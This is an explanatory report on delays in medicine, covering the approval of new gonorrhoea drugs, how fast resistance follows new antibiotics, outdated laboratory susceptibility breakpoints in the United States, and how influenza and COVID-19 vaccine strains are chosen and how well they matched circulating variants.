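A drug approved in one country may still be unavailable in much of the world. Wi's *Antimicrobial resistance in Neisseria gonorrhoeae* describes how gonorrhoea has become resistant to every major drug introduced against it. Ceftriaxone is the last reliable first-choice treatment in most places. In December 2025 the FDA approved two new oral treatments for gonorrhoea, zoliflodacin and gepotidacin, having already approved gepotidacin for urinary infections that March. CIDRAP's *Report highlights 'spots of progress' in a challenging landscape for new antibiotics* (2026) describes the two drugs as the first new oral options for gonorrhoea in decades.

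A year later, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) has only just begun reviewing zoliflodacin. GARDP's *Zoliflodacin accepted for review by EMA as potential new gonorrhoea treatment* (2026) announced on 30 November that the agency had validated the application, meaning the file is complete enough to assess. A standard assessment takes up to 210 days, not counting pauses while the company answers questions, so European approval is likely to come at least eighteen months after the American one.

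Guidelines add a further delay. In 2026 the WHO said it would convene experts later that year to consider whether to recommend the two drugs, as CIDRAP's *Quick takes* reported. Evidence is also still coming in, and *Zoliflodacin Holds Gonorrhea Cure Rates in Chlamydia Coinfected Patients* (Parkinson, 2026) describes results presented in October on people who had both gonorrhea and chlamydia, a common combination in practice.

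For children the delay can be far longer. The FDA approved the tuberculosis drug bedaquiline for adults in 2012, but a version for young children followed only in 2020. The Access to Medicine Foundation, in a report covered by CIDRAP, suggests that companies start studies in children while the adult trials are still running.

### How soon resistance appears after approval

The best attempt to measure how quickly bacteria become resistant to different drugs is *The Emerging Resistance Index* (Garlasco and colleagues, 2025). It covers 13 new antibiotics, using published studies and 38 surveillance systems in the European Union, the United Kingdom and four neighbouring countries. The index combines the proportion of resistant bacteria and its trend, the time from approval to the first detected resistance, the number of outbreaks per year, and how well countries monitor resistance and use of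 the drug.

Resistance developed quickly to every new drug aimed at Gram-negative bacteria, the group that includes the four species in the laboratory study. Cefiderocol and imipenem-relebactam had particularly high scores. Imipenem-relebactam also combines an old β-lactam with a new inhibitor, and Garlasco and colleagues found such combinations especially prone to rapid resistance. This is biologically plausible, since bacteria have been exposed to the older β-lactams for decades.

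In an earlier version of the work, *Identifying quantitative evidence-based parameters to monitor emerging resistance to new antibiotics*, Arieti, Garlasco and colleagues (2023) examined 12 drugs that the EMA had approved since 2012. Resistance to six of them appeared within a year of approval.

The first report of resistance to a new antibiotic may concern a single patient, and its timing depends on which laboratories test for resistance. Only 13 of the 35 surveillance systems that Arieti and colleagues reviewed covered even one new antibiotic. *Surveillance of Resistance to New Antibiotics* (Morel, de Kraker and Harbarth, 2021) had already reported that countries mostly monitor commonly prescribed drugs that have long been on the market. Resistance to a new drug may therefore go unreported because few laboratories test for it.

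England's experience with ceftazidime-avibactam shows that the first report of resistance to a drug is a poor guide to how useful the drug remains. The EMA licensed ceftazidime-avibactam in June 2016, and it went on sale in the United Kingdom nine months later. By June 2018, the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control had warned that resistance had emerged. Yet Guy, Hopkins and colleagues (2025), in *The importance of monitoring a new antibiotic*, found that only 1.3 per cent of tested *E. coli* and 6.1 per cent of tested *K. pneumoniae* were resistant in the year to March 2020.

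Two years earlier the figures had been 8.1 and 14.5 per cent. The drop probably reflects a change in who was tested rather than a fall in resistance. At first only a few laboratories tested for it, and they tested selected samples, presumably from patients whose doctors already suspected resistance. A half-life calculated from those early figures would have been badly wrong.

Of the 968 resistant samples of *E. coli*, *Klebsiella* and their relatives sent to the national reference laboratory, 89 per cent carried a gene for a metallo-β-lactamase, one of a group of enzymes that avibactam never blocked. Among bacteria whose only carbapenemases (enzymes that destroy last-resort β-lactams) were from outside that group, just 2.1 per cent were resistant, and more than half of those came from one outbreak.

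So the drug had kept most of its original effectiveness, but it had never worked well against bacteria that make metallo-β-lactamases. About half of the carbapenemase-producing samples carried a gene for one of these enzymes. The samples came from the kind of infection for which doctors most wanted a new drug, though they were not a random sample of English infections. Aztreonam-avibactam, a later combination, works against many of these bacteria because it pairs the same inhibitor with a β-lactam that metallo-β-lactamases can't destroy. The review of newly approved drugs already lists several ways in which bacteria have become less susceptible to it.

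Guy and colleagues also describe resistance that probably did arise from treatment. One patient's bacteria tested susceptible in 2018 and resistant six weeks later, while the patient was on the drug. The gene for one of the bacteria's enzymes had changed from one variant to another. Such cases would presumably become more common if the drug were used more widely. In March 2020, England's hospitals dispensed only 744 standard daily doses, enough to treat about 24 patients at any one time. Three good years at that level of use are weak evidence of what would happen if thousands of patients took the drug.

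### Saving a drug and paying for it

Hospitals deliberately limit their use of new antibiotics. Antibiotic stewardship means giving patients an antibiotic only when they need one, choosing the narrowest-spectrum drug that will work, and getting the dose and duration right. The WHO sorts antibiotics into Access, Watch and Reserve groups, and its committee put cefiderocol in the Reserve group, which is for last-resort drugs.

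Stewardship lengthens a drug's protection half-life, but the added months are a misleading measure of the benefit. If resistance depended only on the number of doses, halving use would double the half-life, but the drug would still treat the same number of people before it lost half its effect. The benefit comes from reserving doses for people whom older drugs would not cure, since a dose given to someone an older drug would have cured brings resistance closer and saves nobody. Slower use also gives companies time to develop a replacement.

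Those companies are paid by the dose, however, so a drug that doctors hold back earns very little while its patent runs out. The standard example is Achaogen, a Californian company that developed plazomicin for resistant infections. The FDA approved the drug in June 2018 for complicated urinary infections, but not for bloodstream infections, for which Achaogen had recruited very few trial patients. Sales were too low to cover the company's costs, and it filed for bankruptcy in April 2019.

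That failure came after approval, so a faster review would not have prevented it. Research funding alone would not have prevented it either, because Achaogen had already finished the research.

A subscription payment is meant to solve this problem by separating income from sales. A health service pays a fixed fee each year for access to the drug, however much its doctors use. In December 2020 the National Health Service in England began a pilot with ceftazidime-avibactam and cefiderocol, and based the fees on an assessment of each drug's value to the health system. Guy and colleagues report that it awarded the first commercial contracts of this kind in July 2022, after the pilot. The health service has since set up a permanent scheme, open to more drugs and to the rest of the United Kingdom.

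The fee is difficult to set because a high fee depends on the drug being better than the old one for at least some patients, and a non-inferiority trial shows only that it is about as good. The value of keeping a drug in reserve also depends on future resistance, which nobody can predict well. If the assessors set the fee too low, the company may still fail, but if they set it too high, the health service is committed to paying for a drug that resistance may soon make less effective.

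The bigger limitation is scale, because British payments can't make up for low sales in the rest of the world. Between the 2021 and 2026 editions of the Access to Medicine Foundation's report, the number of projects at large research-based companies fell from 92 to 60, half of them GSK's. Small companies originated four of the seven promising products that the report highlights, but CIDRAP quotes one of the report's co-authors as saying that many of the small firms the foundation assessed in 2018 no longer exist. With fewer drugs in development, the replacement interval is likely to grow, and hospitals will have to make existing drugs last longer.

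## Laboratory tests for resistance and their outdated cut-offs

To make existing antibiotics last, doctors need to know which ones will still work on a particular patient's infection. To find out, a laboratory grows bacteria from the patient and tests them against a range of drugs. Many American laboratories have interpreted their results with cut-offs that experts replaced years earlier, so a report can be wrong even when the measurement is accurate.

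### One bacterium, two answers

A typical test exposes the bacteria to a series of drug concentrations, each double the one before. The lowest concentration that stops growth is the minimum inhibitory concentration (MIC). The laboratory compares the MIC with the breakpoints and reports the bacteria to the doctor as susceptible, intermediate or resistant.

Suppose *Klebsiella pneumoniae* from a patient's blood grows in 2 micrograms of meropenem per millilitre but not in 4, so its MIC is 4. Meropenem is a carbapenem, a last-resort antibiotic related to penicillin. Under the American breakpoint used before 2010, an MIC of 4 or less was classed as susceptible, and the laboratory would have told the doctor that meropenem should work. Since 2010, only an MIC of 1 or less has been classed as susceptible. An MIC of 2 is now intermediate and 4 is resistant, so the laboratory would tell the doctor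 not to expect meropenem to work.

The Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI), which sets breakpoints that laboratories use in many countries, made this change because bacteria with carbapenem-destroying enzymes had started to spread. Contagion's *The Importance of Maintaining Antibiotic Breakpoints* explains that some of these bacteria had MICs low enough to be classed as susceptible. CLSI expected the lower breakpoint to catch nearly all of them, so it dropped the requirement to test for the enzymes. *The shift from "MIC-Only" back to carbapenemase testing among carbapenem-resistant Enterobacterales* reports that CLSI has since returned to enzyme testing. This return makes sense because doctors now have drugs, such as ceftazidime-avibactam, that work against some of the enzymes but not others.

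Some revisions correct an old mistake rather than respond to a change in the bacteria. CLSI lowered the breakpoints for ciprofloxacin and levofloxacin in 2019 because new data on how the drugs behave in the body indicated that the old ones were too high. A delay in such a case prolongs the mistake, and the idea of a protection half-life doesn't apply.

### The American queue

A CLSI working group proposes a new breakpoint to the full subcommittee, whose members vote at meetings in January and June (Contagion, *What's New in 2025*, 2026). CLSI publishes the approved changes in a yearly edition of its standard.

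The FDA's drug centre then decides whether to recognise the new breakpoint, decline it or set a different one. Since 2007 the FDA has allowed newly cleared test devices to report only breakpoints that it recognises, according to the American Society for Microbiology's *Regulatory Hurdles for Updating Breakpoints* (2024), whose author works for the test manufacturer bioMérieux. If the FDA declines, manufacturers can't get clearance for the new breakpoint.

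Next, the manufacturer may have to prove to the separate FDA centre that regulates devices that its machine gives acceptable results with the new breakpoint. The study and the clearance can take years, according to the society's *Updating Breakpoints in Antimicrobial Susceptibility Testing*. Sometimes the test doesn't include concentrations low enough for the new breakpoint, so the manufacturer must also redesign it.

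*Raising the Bar* (Simner, Rauch and colleagues, 2022) explains that a device must use current breakpoints when the FDA first clears it, but no rule requires the manufacturer to update them afterwards. A machine cleared before 2010 can therefore keep using the breakpoints of that time. Manufacturers say that updating is expensive and takes resources away from developing faster and more accurate tests.

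A manufacturer that updates the breakpoints on an old device may have to narrow the device's approved uses. The FDA cleared many early devices for broad groups such as "clinically significant gram-negative bacilli". Under guidance from 2009, the manufacturer of a device with new breakpoints can generally claim only the species listed on the drug's own label. For serious infections, the label for cefazolin, an older antibiotic related to penicillin, lists only two Gram-negative species. The manufacturer can add a few similar bacteria to its study, but it can't keep the broad claim. The rule was meant to raise the standard of evidence, but it also gives manufacturers a reason to leave old breakpoints in place.

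Each laboratory makes the final decision about which breakpoint to use. It can adopt a new one before the manufacturer has clearance if it first runs its own validation study. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the FDA supply a set of 30 bacteria to help with these studies. A laboratory without the staff or expertise can keep the old breakpoint, and until 2024 no accrediting body objected.

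Manufacturers outside the United States can often update a device without asking a regulator again. The American Society for Microbiology points to an international standard for testing how accurately a machine measures the MIC, regardless of the breakpoint. Once a machine has passed, a new breakpoint can take effect immediately. This makes sense because the measurement is the difficult part to check, and the breakpoint is just a number applied to it. Several manufacturers sell the same system with current breakpoints abroad and obsolete ones in the United States.

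### A simulated delay in Orange County

CLSI lowered the carbapenem breakpoints in 2010, but the FDA took 32 to 42 months, depending on the drug, to pass the new criteria on to manufacturers. In *Impact of Delays*, Bartsch, Huang and colleagues (2016) used a simulation to estimate the harm from this delay in the 28 hospitals and 74 nursing homes for adults in Orange County, California. Simulated patients moved between these facilities according to real admission data from 2011 and 2012.

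The hazard is a group of carbapenem-resistant gut bacteria, which people can carry and pass on without being ill. In the model, hospitals swab every patient transferred from another hospital or a nursing home. They put known carriers in single rooms, where staff wear gowns and gloves, and this halves transmission. The new breakpoint identifies 90.1 per cent of the resistant bacteria. The old one identifies 76.3 per cent, about 85 per cent as many, so hospitals that use it isolate fewer carriers.

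A delay of two and a half years, used to approximate the remaining gap of 32 months, led to 1,821 additional carriers (95 per cent confidence interval 1,010 to 2,632). A one-year delay led to 264, which could be due to chance, and a five-year delay led to 8,498.

These are probably not counts of separate people. Bartsch and colleagues also equate the 1,821 carriers with an average of 31 extra transmissions across the county, and don't explain how the two figures fit together. The larger figure may include the same carriers many times. The relative sizes are more informative. A delay five times as long produced 15 times as many transmissions and 32 times as many carriers, because each carrier a hospital misses can infect others. Each further month of delay loses less value than the one before in the retained-value formula, but can do more harm than the one before when the hazard is contagious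 and the detector is faulty.

Bartsch and colleagues recommend keeping such delays under a year and a half because shorter ones made no statistically significant difference. This is a weak basis for a limit, since statistical significance in a simulation depends partly on how many times the researchers run it, and the average harm after one year was already above zero.

The model assumes that every hospital screens transferred patients and isolates carriers. Real hospitals may not do this, so the model probably overstates what a better breakpoint would achieve. It covers an early stage of the epidemic, and a delay would do more damage where the bacteria were already common. It counts carriers but does not estimate illness or death. It also does not account for false alarms, although the new breakpoint wrongly flags 2.7 per cent of the other bacteria, compared with 0.3 per cent for the old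 one.

The real delay was also longer than the modeled delay, which ends when the FDA acts. When Bartsch and colleagues wrote in 2016, the manufacturers of two widely used machines, Vitek 2 and MicroScan, still had not installed CLSI's 2010 breakpoints.

### How many laboratories were behind

The College of American Pathologists, which accredits laboratories around the world, asked its members in June 2019 which breakpoints they used. Simner and colleagues analysed replies from 1,258 American laboratories and 232 in other countries. The table gives the highest MIC that counted as susceptible, in micrograms per millilitre, and the share of laboratories still using the obsolete breakpoint.

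| Drug and bacteria | Revised by CLSI | Old → new | Obsolete, US | Obsolete, abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceftazidime, Enterobacterales | 2010 | 8 → 4 | 40.7% | 18.4% |
| Ceftriaxone, Enterobacterales | 2010 | 8 → 1 | 38.3% | 17.7% |
| Meropenem, Enterobacterales | 2010 | 4 → 1 | 37.9% | 20.3% |
| Piperacillin-tazobactam, *P. aeruginosa* | 2012 | 64 → 16 | 47.5% | 23.9% |
| Imipenem, *A. baumannii* | 2014 | 4 → 2 | 53.2% | 23.6% |
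| Levofloxacin, Enterobacterales | 2019 | 2 → 0.5 | 70.0% | 43.7% |
| Ciprofloxacin, Enterobacterales | 2019 | 1 → 0.25 | 70.5% | 40.8% |

(Enterobacterales are the order of bacteria that includes *E. coli* and *Klebsiella*.)

The survey found that 37.9 to 70.5 per cent of American laboratories used obsolete breakpoints, depending on the drug, compared with 17.7 to 43.7 per cent abroad. The highest figures in both ranges are for drugs whose breakpoints CLSI had revised only that year, so they are only weak evidence that laboratories were slow to update. The meropenem figure is more worrying, because laboratories had had nine years to adopt the revised breakpoints.

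Of the laboratories that explained why they were behind or unsure, 55.9 per cent had no update in progress. About half of these blamed the manufacturer, 23 per cent lacked staff, money or other resources, and 13 per cent had overlooked the change or didn't know they had to do anything. Many wrongly believed that their machines updated automatically. Only four laboratories said they didn't want to update.

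The differences between machines suggest that the laboratories were right to blame the manufacturers. BD's Phoenix system had FDA clearance for most of the new breakpoints, and 88 per cent of its American users applied the current one for meropenem, compared with 63 per cent for Vitek 2 and 56 per cent for MicroScan. National rules seem to matter too, since 82 per cent of Vitek 2 users abroad had the current ceftriaxone breakpoint but only 61 per cent of American users did.

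The survey probably understates the problem. Laboratories reported on themselves, a third of the American ones didn't reply, and those accredited by the College have to meet higher standards than the legal minimum.

The FDA knew little about this. Xconomy's *Antibiotic Development* (2020) reported that in 2020 the FDA told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that outdated breakpoints "should be a rare occurrence". The FDA had carried out one limited survey since the end of 2017. It expected customer demand to make manufacturers update their breakpoints. Simner and colleagues reply that many customers didn't know about the problem, that no competing machine had current breakpoints for every drug, and that changing machines is daunting for a laboratory.

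### Speeding up the FDA's decision

Before 2017, device manufacturers could adopt a new breakpoint only after the drug company had revised the drug's label and the FDA had reviewed the revision, according to Infection Control Today. Drug companies had little reason to hurry if the antibiotic was old and cheap.

The 21st Century Cures Act, which became law in December 2016, removed that dependence. The FDA can now recognise CLSI's breakpoints directly by listing them on a web page, and it must make any appropriate updates at least every six months, according to the FDA's *21st Century Cures Act* (2025). The agency can still decline to recognise a CLSI breakpoint.

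In January 2023 four professional bodies wrote to the FDA that the Act had not significantly increased the agency's acceptance of updated breakpoints. In their letter, which the College of American Pathologists (2023) published, they gave the example of daptomycin, which doctors often use against *Enterococcus faecium*. The original trials had included too few such infections to set a breakpoint. The high doses that doctors now use work only on some strains, so without a test they could not tell whether the drug was likely to work. The FDA recognised a breakpoint in August 2024. Late that year there were still more than 100 differences between its breakpoints and CLSI's, according to CLSI (2025).

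In January 2025 the FDA recognised a large number of CLSI's breakpoints at once. *Major updates to FDA-recognized Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute breakpoints* (Humphries and Simner, 2025) calls this an "unprecedented step". Many of the breakpoints concern uncommon bacteria that nobody is likely to study in a large trial, so the FDA was in effect accepting less evidence. It also reversed its default, so its web page now lists only exceptions and additions, and laboratories can assume that it accepts everything else in the CLSI editions it recognises. The FDA recognised the 2026 edition of the main standard on 5 February 2026, according to its *Notices of Updates*.

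Contested breakpoints can still take a long time to be recognised. CLSI published lower breakpoints for the aminoglycosides, a family that includes gentamicin and amikacin, in March 2023. The FDA declined to recognise them in April and accepted them in October 2025, 31 months after publication. That delay was almost the same as the shortest one for the carbapenems. There is good reason for caution, because a breakpoint that is too low labels treatable infections as resistant and pushes doctors towards the drugs they are trying to save. During the delay, *Overview of changes in the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute Performance Standards* suggested that laboratories could withhold gentamicin results for *P. aeruginosa* or report every sample as resistant.

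### Getting new breakpoints into laboratories

Testing machines are not automatically updated when the FDA recognises a new breakpoint. In September 2023 the FDA issued guidance that lets manufacturers of new and older devices use a change plan approved in advance. With such a plan, a manufacturer can reanalyse its existing data against a new breakpoint and change the label without another application. The plan covers only breakpoints that the FDA recognises, and it can't help if the test lacks the drug concentrations needed to apply them.

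In *Antibiotic Resistance* (2020), the GAO asked the FDA to monitor outdated breakpoints. By July 2025, according to the GAO's later updates, the FDA had received revised labels from most major manufacturers, and some were submitting change plans. The GAO accepted this as sufficient. The labels are a good sign, but a laboratory may still have to install new software or buy different test panels.

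Since 1 January 2024, the College of American Pathologists has required the laboratories it accredits to use current breakpoints. Those in the United States must adopt each new breakpoint within three years of the FDA publishing it (Newitt, 2023). If the manufacturer hasn't updated the machine, the laboratory must validate the breakpoint itself or switch to another method. Accredited laboratories can therefore no longer wait indefinitely for an update, but the College accredits only about 44 per cent of American clinical laboratories.

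The three-year period is also twice as long as the delay Bartsch and colleagues recommended, and it starts only after the FDA has acted. For the aminoglycosides, the deadline is October 2028, more than five and a half years after CLSI published the new breakpoints.

Adoption was improving before either measure took effect. *Trends in resistant Enterobacteriaceae and Acinetobacter species in hospitalized patients* cites a study in which 5 of 25 community hospitals had adopted the 2010 carbapenem breakpoints by the end of 2012. In 2016, 23 per cent of hospitals in a much larger CDC survey still used the old breakpoints, according to *The Practical Problem With Carbapenem Testing and Reporting Accurate Bacterial Susceptibilities*. Nkwata, England and colleagues (2024), in *Uptake of Revised CLSI Breakpoints and Potential Impact*, looked at 741 hospitals in 2022 and found that 75 to 93 per cent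 had adopted each of six revisions made from 2010 to 2019. These hospitals were already sending detailed resistance data to the CDC, so they may be better organised than most.

These figures all predate the accreditation rule and the FDA's guidance, so they cannot show whether either worked. The CDC could find out from its annual hospital survey, a recent version of which still includes a question about whether the laboratory has adopted the 2010 carbapenem breakpoints.

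Old breakpoints also distort the statistics that would reveal growing resistance. Nkwata and colleagues found that 14.9 per cent of *P. aeruginosa* samples were not susceptible to carbapenems in hospitals with the revised breakpoints, compared with 10.1 per cent in hospitals without them. Some of that gap may exist because the hospitals that had updated treated sicker patients. But fewer of the same bacteria count as resistant under a higher cut-off, so hospitals with outdated tests may see less reason to replace them.

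## Vaccine strain updates for influenza and COVID-19

Influenza vaccine makers change the active ingredient of their product almost every year, whereas American laboratories can take years to adopt one new breakpoint. Regulators do not require new proof that the updated vaccine prevents illness, so the yearly review adds little to the wait.

### The influenza year

Throughout the year, clinics swab patients with flu symptoms, and national laboratories send a selection of the viruses to a few specialised centres. These centres sequence the viruses' genes and test how well antibodies to the current vaccine strains recognise them. An advisory group uses the results to recommend strains for the next vaccine (WHO, 2026).

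For the northern winter, the group meets in late February, and the FDA's advisers meet in March. Specialist laboratories prepare seed viruses, often by combining the surface proteins of the chosen strain with the inner genes of a strain that grows well in eggs. Manufacturers then grow the three strains separately until early summer, usually in hens' eggs. Many start on one strain before the February meeting and accept the loss if the experts choose another. Other laboratories prepare the chemicals used to measure how much of each strain a batch contains. Over the summer, the companies blend the strains, fill syringes and test batches, and the first doses reach pharmacies in August or September.

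Most people get vaccinated between September and November, and the vaccine takes about two weeks to protect them. Influenza often peaks between December and February, ten to twelve months after the strains were chosen.

A strain change needs no new efficacy trial because the licence covers the method of making the vaccine, and regulators treat the new strain as an amendment to that licence. The company shows that it has made the right strain at the right strength. An efficacy trial would have to count illnesses through a winter, so its results would arrive after the vaccine's only season. The European Union used to require a yearly trial that measured antibodies in about a hundred people, but dropped the requirement around 2015.

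Nobody knows how well a particular year's vaccine prevents illness until people are using it. The first good estimates usually come in February, after most people who get the vaccine that season have had their dose. Those estimates can improve the advice given to doctors, but they come too late to change that winter's vaccine.

### Antibodies as a surrogate

When regulators do ask for evidence from people, they often accept antibody levels. Influenza virus makes red blood cells clump together, and the usual test measures how well a person's antibodies prevent this. A technician repeatedly doubles the dilution of the person's serum (the liquid part of blood) to find the weakest mixture that still prevents clumping. A titre of 40 means the serum still prevented clumping at a dilution of one in 40.

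Researchers in the early 1970s deliberately infected volunteers with influenza and found that an antibody titre of roughly 40 protected about half of them. A titre of 40 became the conventional threshold. FDA guidance from 2007 lets a company seek accelerated approval of a new seasonal vaccine if enough vaccinated people reach that threshold. For adults under 65, the company must show with 95 per cent confidence that at least 70 per cent do. It must then confirm the vaccine's benefit in a later trial.

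The threshold is convenient, but it makes the gradual relationship between titre and protection look sudden. A person whose titre falls from 40 to 20, one step on the test, still has some protection but now counts as unprotected. The test also doesn't measure other parts of the immune response, such as cells that kill infected cells.

### How much protection was left against subclade K

Subclade K emerged in the spring and summer of 2025, after the vaccine strain was chosen in February. Its haemagglutinin differed from that of the vaccine strain by 11 mutations. In September the WHO reported that serum from ferrets exposed to the vaccine strain reacted poorly to subclade K.

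Ferret tests are good at showing that two viruses differ because the animals have never had influenza before, so their antibodies reflect a single exposure. Most adults have had several infections, and many have had several vaccinations, so they may have antibodies that recognise features shared by old and new strains.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Antibodies Elicited by the 2025–2026 Influenza Vaccine*, tested serum from 76 American adults before vaccination and about four weeks after it. Afterwards, average titres were about half as high against subclade K as against the vaccine strain. The share of people with titres at or above the threshold of 40 rose from 11 to 39 per cent for subclade K, and from 39 to 71 per cent for the vaccine strain.

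Much of that gap existed before anyone in the study received the new vaccine, when 8 people reached the threshold for subclade K and 30 reached it for the vaccine strain. Vaccination raised those numbers by almost the same amount, to 30 and 54.

These numbers also allow a crude prediction of effectiveness, if we assume that everyone at or above the threshold is fully protected and everyone below it is unprotected. Vaccination would then cut the unprotected share from 61 to 29 per cent for the vaccine strain, an effectiveness of 52 per cent, and from 89 to 61 per cent for subclade K, an effectiveness of 32 per cent. The vaccine would be about three-fifths as effective against subclade K as against the vaccine strain. The assumption is plainly false, and the sample was small, with 76 people, 69 of whom had also been vaccinated the year before. But the prediction of 32 per cent is close to what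 researchers later measured in patients.

| Country | Outcome prevented | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Outpatient visit | 38–41% | 22–34% |
| United States | Hospital admission | 41% | 30% |
| England | Hospital visit or admission | 65–70% | 20–30% |

The American figures are interim results that CIDRAP reported in March 2026, and the English ones come from the UK Health Security Agency's *Are we seeing an early flu season?* (2026). Both sets cover all influenza, although subclade K was the main strain in both countries. CIDRAP's *WHO updates all 3 viral strains* gives interim Canadian figures by strain. The vaccine prevented 37 per cent of subclade K illnesses that needed medical care, and 31 per cent of those caused by H1N1, the other influenza A subtype. The Canadian flu researcher Danuta Skowronski said the 40 per cent result for H3N2 as a whole was not much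 lower than in previous years.

It is harder to say what a well-matched vaccine would have achieved that winter. *This season's flu shot is a partial match again* (Gounder, 2026) reports that American adults had 63 to 66 per cent protection against influenza B, whose vaccine strain was a better match. But influenza B is a different virus, and vaccines tend to do worse against H3N2 even in good years. Compared with earlier H3N2 seasons, the vaccine worked nearly as well as usual, although some of those seasons also had imperfect matches.

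The difference between English children and adults is larger than any difference between countries. Most vaccinated children in England receive a weakened live virus as a nasal spray, while adults get an injection. The different vaccines may explain part of the gap, but so may children's shorter history of infection, and the figures can't separate the two causes.

Partial protection can still do a lot of good when many people have it. The UK Health Security Agency cites modelling that suggests vaccination prevented around 100,000 hospital admissions and 7,000 deaths in England. The benefit to each person was small. Gounder describes a study of American veterans in which vaccination prevented about five emergency visits or hospital stays for every 10,000 people vaccinated.

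Subclade K also appeared too late for the 2026 southern vaccine, because the WHO chose those strains in September 2025. It made up most of the H3N2 viruses that laboratories analysed during the southern winter, but according to Gavi's *How bad will the upcoming flu season be?*, that season was not unusually severe. The variant was missing from two vaccines in a row but did not cause the disaster that many researchers had feared.

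### The 2026–27 vaccine

In February 2026 the WHO replaced all three strains in the flu vaccine for the next northern winter. The new H3N2 strain is from subclade K, so it fits the virus that caused last year's mismatch. H1N1 then changed, and the vaccine is now a weaker fit for it.

Jesse Bloom's laboratory in Seattle tested 355 blood samples against 148 recent strains over the summer. Gounder reports that antibodies were less effective at blocking H1N1 viruses with the G155E mutation, with the largest drop in people under about 25. The team also tested Australians who had received a vaccine with the same H1N1 strain. Their antibodies against the mutated viruses still rose, though less in some people. Bloom called the vaccine "partially mismatched" but close enough to give some boost.

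CIDRAP's *WHO selects viruses for 2027 southern hemisphere flu shots* reports that the WHO reviewed the evidence again in September and kept the same three strains for the southern winter of 2027. Southern countries will therefore use an H1N1 strain that experts already know has started to drift. Replacing it would have helped only if a better candidate was ready and likely to match the following winter's viruses.

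There are no effectiveness estimates yet for 2026–27. American public health laboratories typed few viruses in late September, and nearly all were H1N1, while England had a mixture of H1N1 and H3N2. By mid-November influenza was increasing in England but still at a low level, according to the UK Health Security Agency's *National flu and COVID-19 surveillance report* (2026). Vaccine coverage among people aged 65 and over was 65.8 per cent, two points lower than a year earlier. If the vaccine is about 30 per cent effective, a two-point change in coverage matters much less than a change of a few points in effectiveness, but a health service has more control over coverage.

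### COVID-19 updates and the variants they met

COVID-19 has no fixed season and no agreed antibody threshold for protection. Regulators infer that an updated vaccine will protect people if it produces at least as strong an antibody response to its target strain as the earlier vaccine did to its own. Only the original 2020 trials counted illnesses, so the evidence for later versions depends on a series of these comparisons leading back to those trials.

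In August 2022 the FDA authorised the first American update to the COVID-19 vaccines, which targeted the variants BA.4 and BA.5. The agency had to infer how the new version would work in people from human data on a similar vaccine, aimed at the earlier variant BA.1, and from antibody results in mice given the new version. Waiting for human results would have delayed the doses until late autumn, when other variants were taking over.

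The strain is now chosen in May or June. According to the FDA (2026), its staff talk with manufacturers about their laboratory and clinical data and any production problems that might affect supply. The dates below are for the United States, and the last column gives the main variant circulating around the time doses arrived.

| Season | Advisers met | Vaccine target | FDA permission | Variant when doses arrived |
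|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 28 June | BA.4/BA.5 and the original strain | 31 August | BA.5 |
| 2023–24 | 15 June | XBB.1.5 | 11 September | EG.5 and other relatives of XBB |
| 2024–25 | 5 June | KP.2 or JN.1 | 22–30 August | KP.3.1.1 |
| 2025–26 | 22 May | LP.8.1 or JN.1 | 27 August | XFG |
| 2026–27 | 28 May | XFG | Late August | XFG |

In three of the five years, another variant had overtaken the target by the time people could get the vaccine. The mismatch was especially clear in 2025, when the target was LP.8.1. In May 2026, Colpitts (2026) noted in *2026-2027 COVID-19 Vaccine Update*, a presentation for the manufacturer Sanofi, that LP.8.1 had not circulated for about nine months. It must have almost disappeared at about the time the FDA approved vaccines against it.

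These mismatches were smaller than the variant names suggest. EG.5 was a close relative of XBB.1.5, and KP.2, KP.3.1.1, LP.8.1 and XFG all belong to the JN.1 family. A vaccine against one member of a family usually raises antibodies against the others. The larger mismatch came in the winter of 2023–24, when JN.1 displaced the XBB family after most people had received their XBB.1.5 dose.

CDC researchers led by Ruth Link-Gelles measured the effect of that jump. Two to four months after vaccination, the XBB.1.5 vaccine was 49 per cent effective against illness probably caused by JN.1, compared with 60 per cent against other variants. It was therefore about four-fifths as effective against JN.1, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped widely. Protection also falls as antibodies decline in the months after a dose, even if the virus stays the same, and a better choice of variant can't prevent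 that. A person vaccinated long before a wave may lose more protection to this decline than to the mismatch.

In 2026 the two main advisory groups disagreed about which variant COVID-19 vaccines should target. A WHO group preferred to keep LP.8.1 but said manufacturers could also use XFG, according to Axios' *FDA vaccine advisers recommend updating COVID shots* (2026). The FDA's advisers chose XFG. According to an FDA presentation, vaccines against either variant produced antibodies that also worked against related JN.1 viruses. The disagreement therefore probably made little difference to patients.

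BA.3.2, which comes from outside the JN.1 family, was a harder problem. The same presentation described antibody levels against it as much lower after an LP.8.1 or XFG vaccine. A BA.3.2 vaccine would do better against that variant but might protect less well against the JN.1 family, which still caused most infections. The advisers had to weigh this trade-off without knowing whether BA.3.2 would spread.

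Colpitts argued that XFG would protect against both, citing a difference between mice and people like the one between ferrets and people in influenza. In mice with no earlier exposure, vaccination against BA.3.2 produced little response to JN.1. But people who had received a JN.1 vaccine had similar antibody levels against BA.3.2 and XFG. The human result is reassuring, though it comes from 55 people and from a company that was already making XFG doses when the advisers met.

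Manufacturing can also narrow the choice of strain. A company that needs several months to make a protein vaccine has to commit to a strain before the vote, and the advisers know that choosing a different one could mean fewer doses. The FDA approved XFG vaccines from Moderna, Pfizer and Sanofi in late August 2026. XFG had caused about 40 per cent of American cases in July, according to ABC News' *FDA approves updated COVID vaccines. Here's what you need to know* (2026). *COVID-19 Genomic Sequencing analysis* (Honey, 2026), which compiles sequences shared by laboratories, shows that XFG's descendants were still circulating in late October, alongside other branches of the JN.1 family.

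### The FDA's demand for new trials

In May 2025 the FDA stopped accepting antibody evidence alone for COVID-19 vaccines in healthy people under 65. For this group, it would expect a randomised trial that counted illnesses. Antibody results would still be enough for people aged 65 and over and for younger people with a condition that raises their risk of severe COVID-19. Vinay Prasad and Martin Makary, then the agency's vaccine chief and commissioner, announced the policy in *An Evidence-Based Approach to Covid-19 Vaccination*, an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

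Prasad and Makary argued that the benefit of another dose was uncertain for healthy people who had already had several doses, an infection or both. They pointed out that many other rich countries recommended boosters only for older and high-risk people. Few Americans were taking the yearly dose, and the two officials thought better evidence might restore trust. They wanted trials to follow participants for at least six months, so that a brief rise in protection would not be enough.

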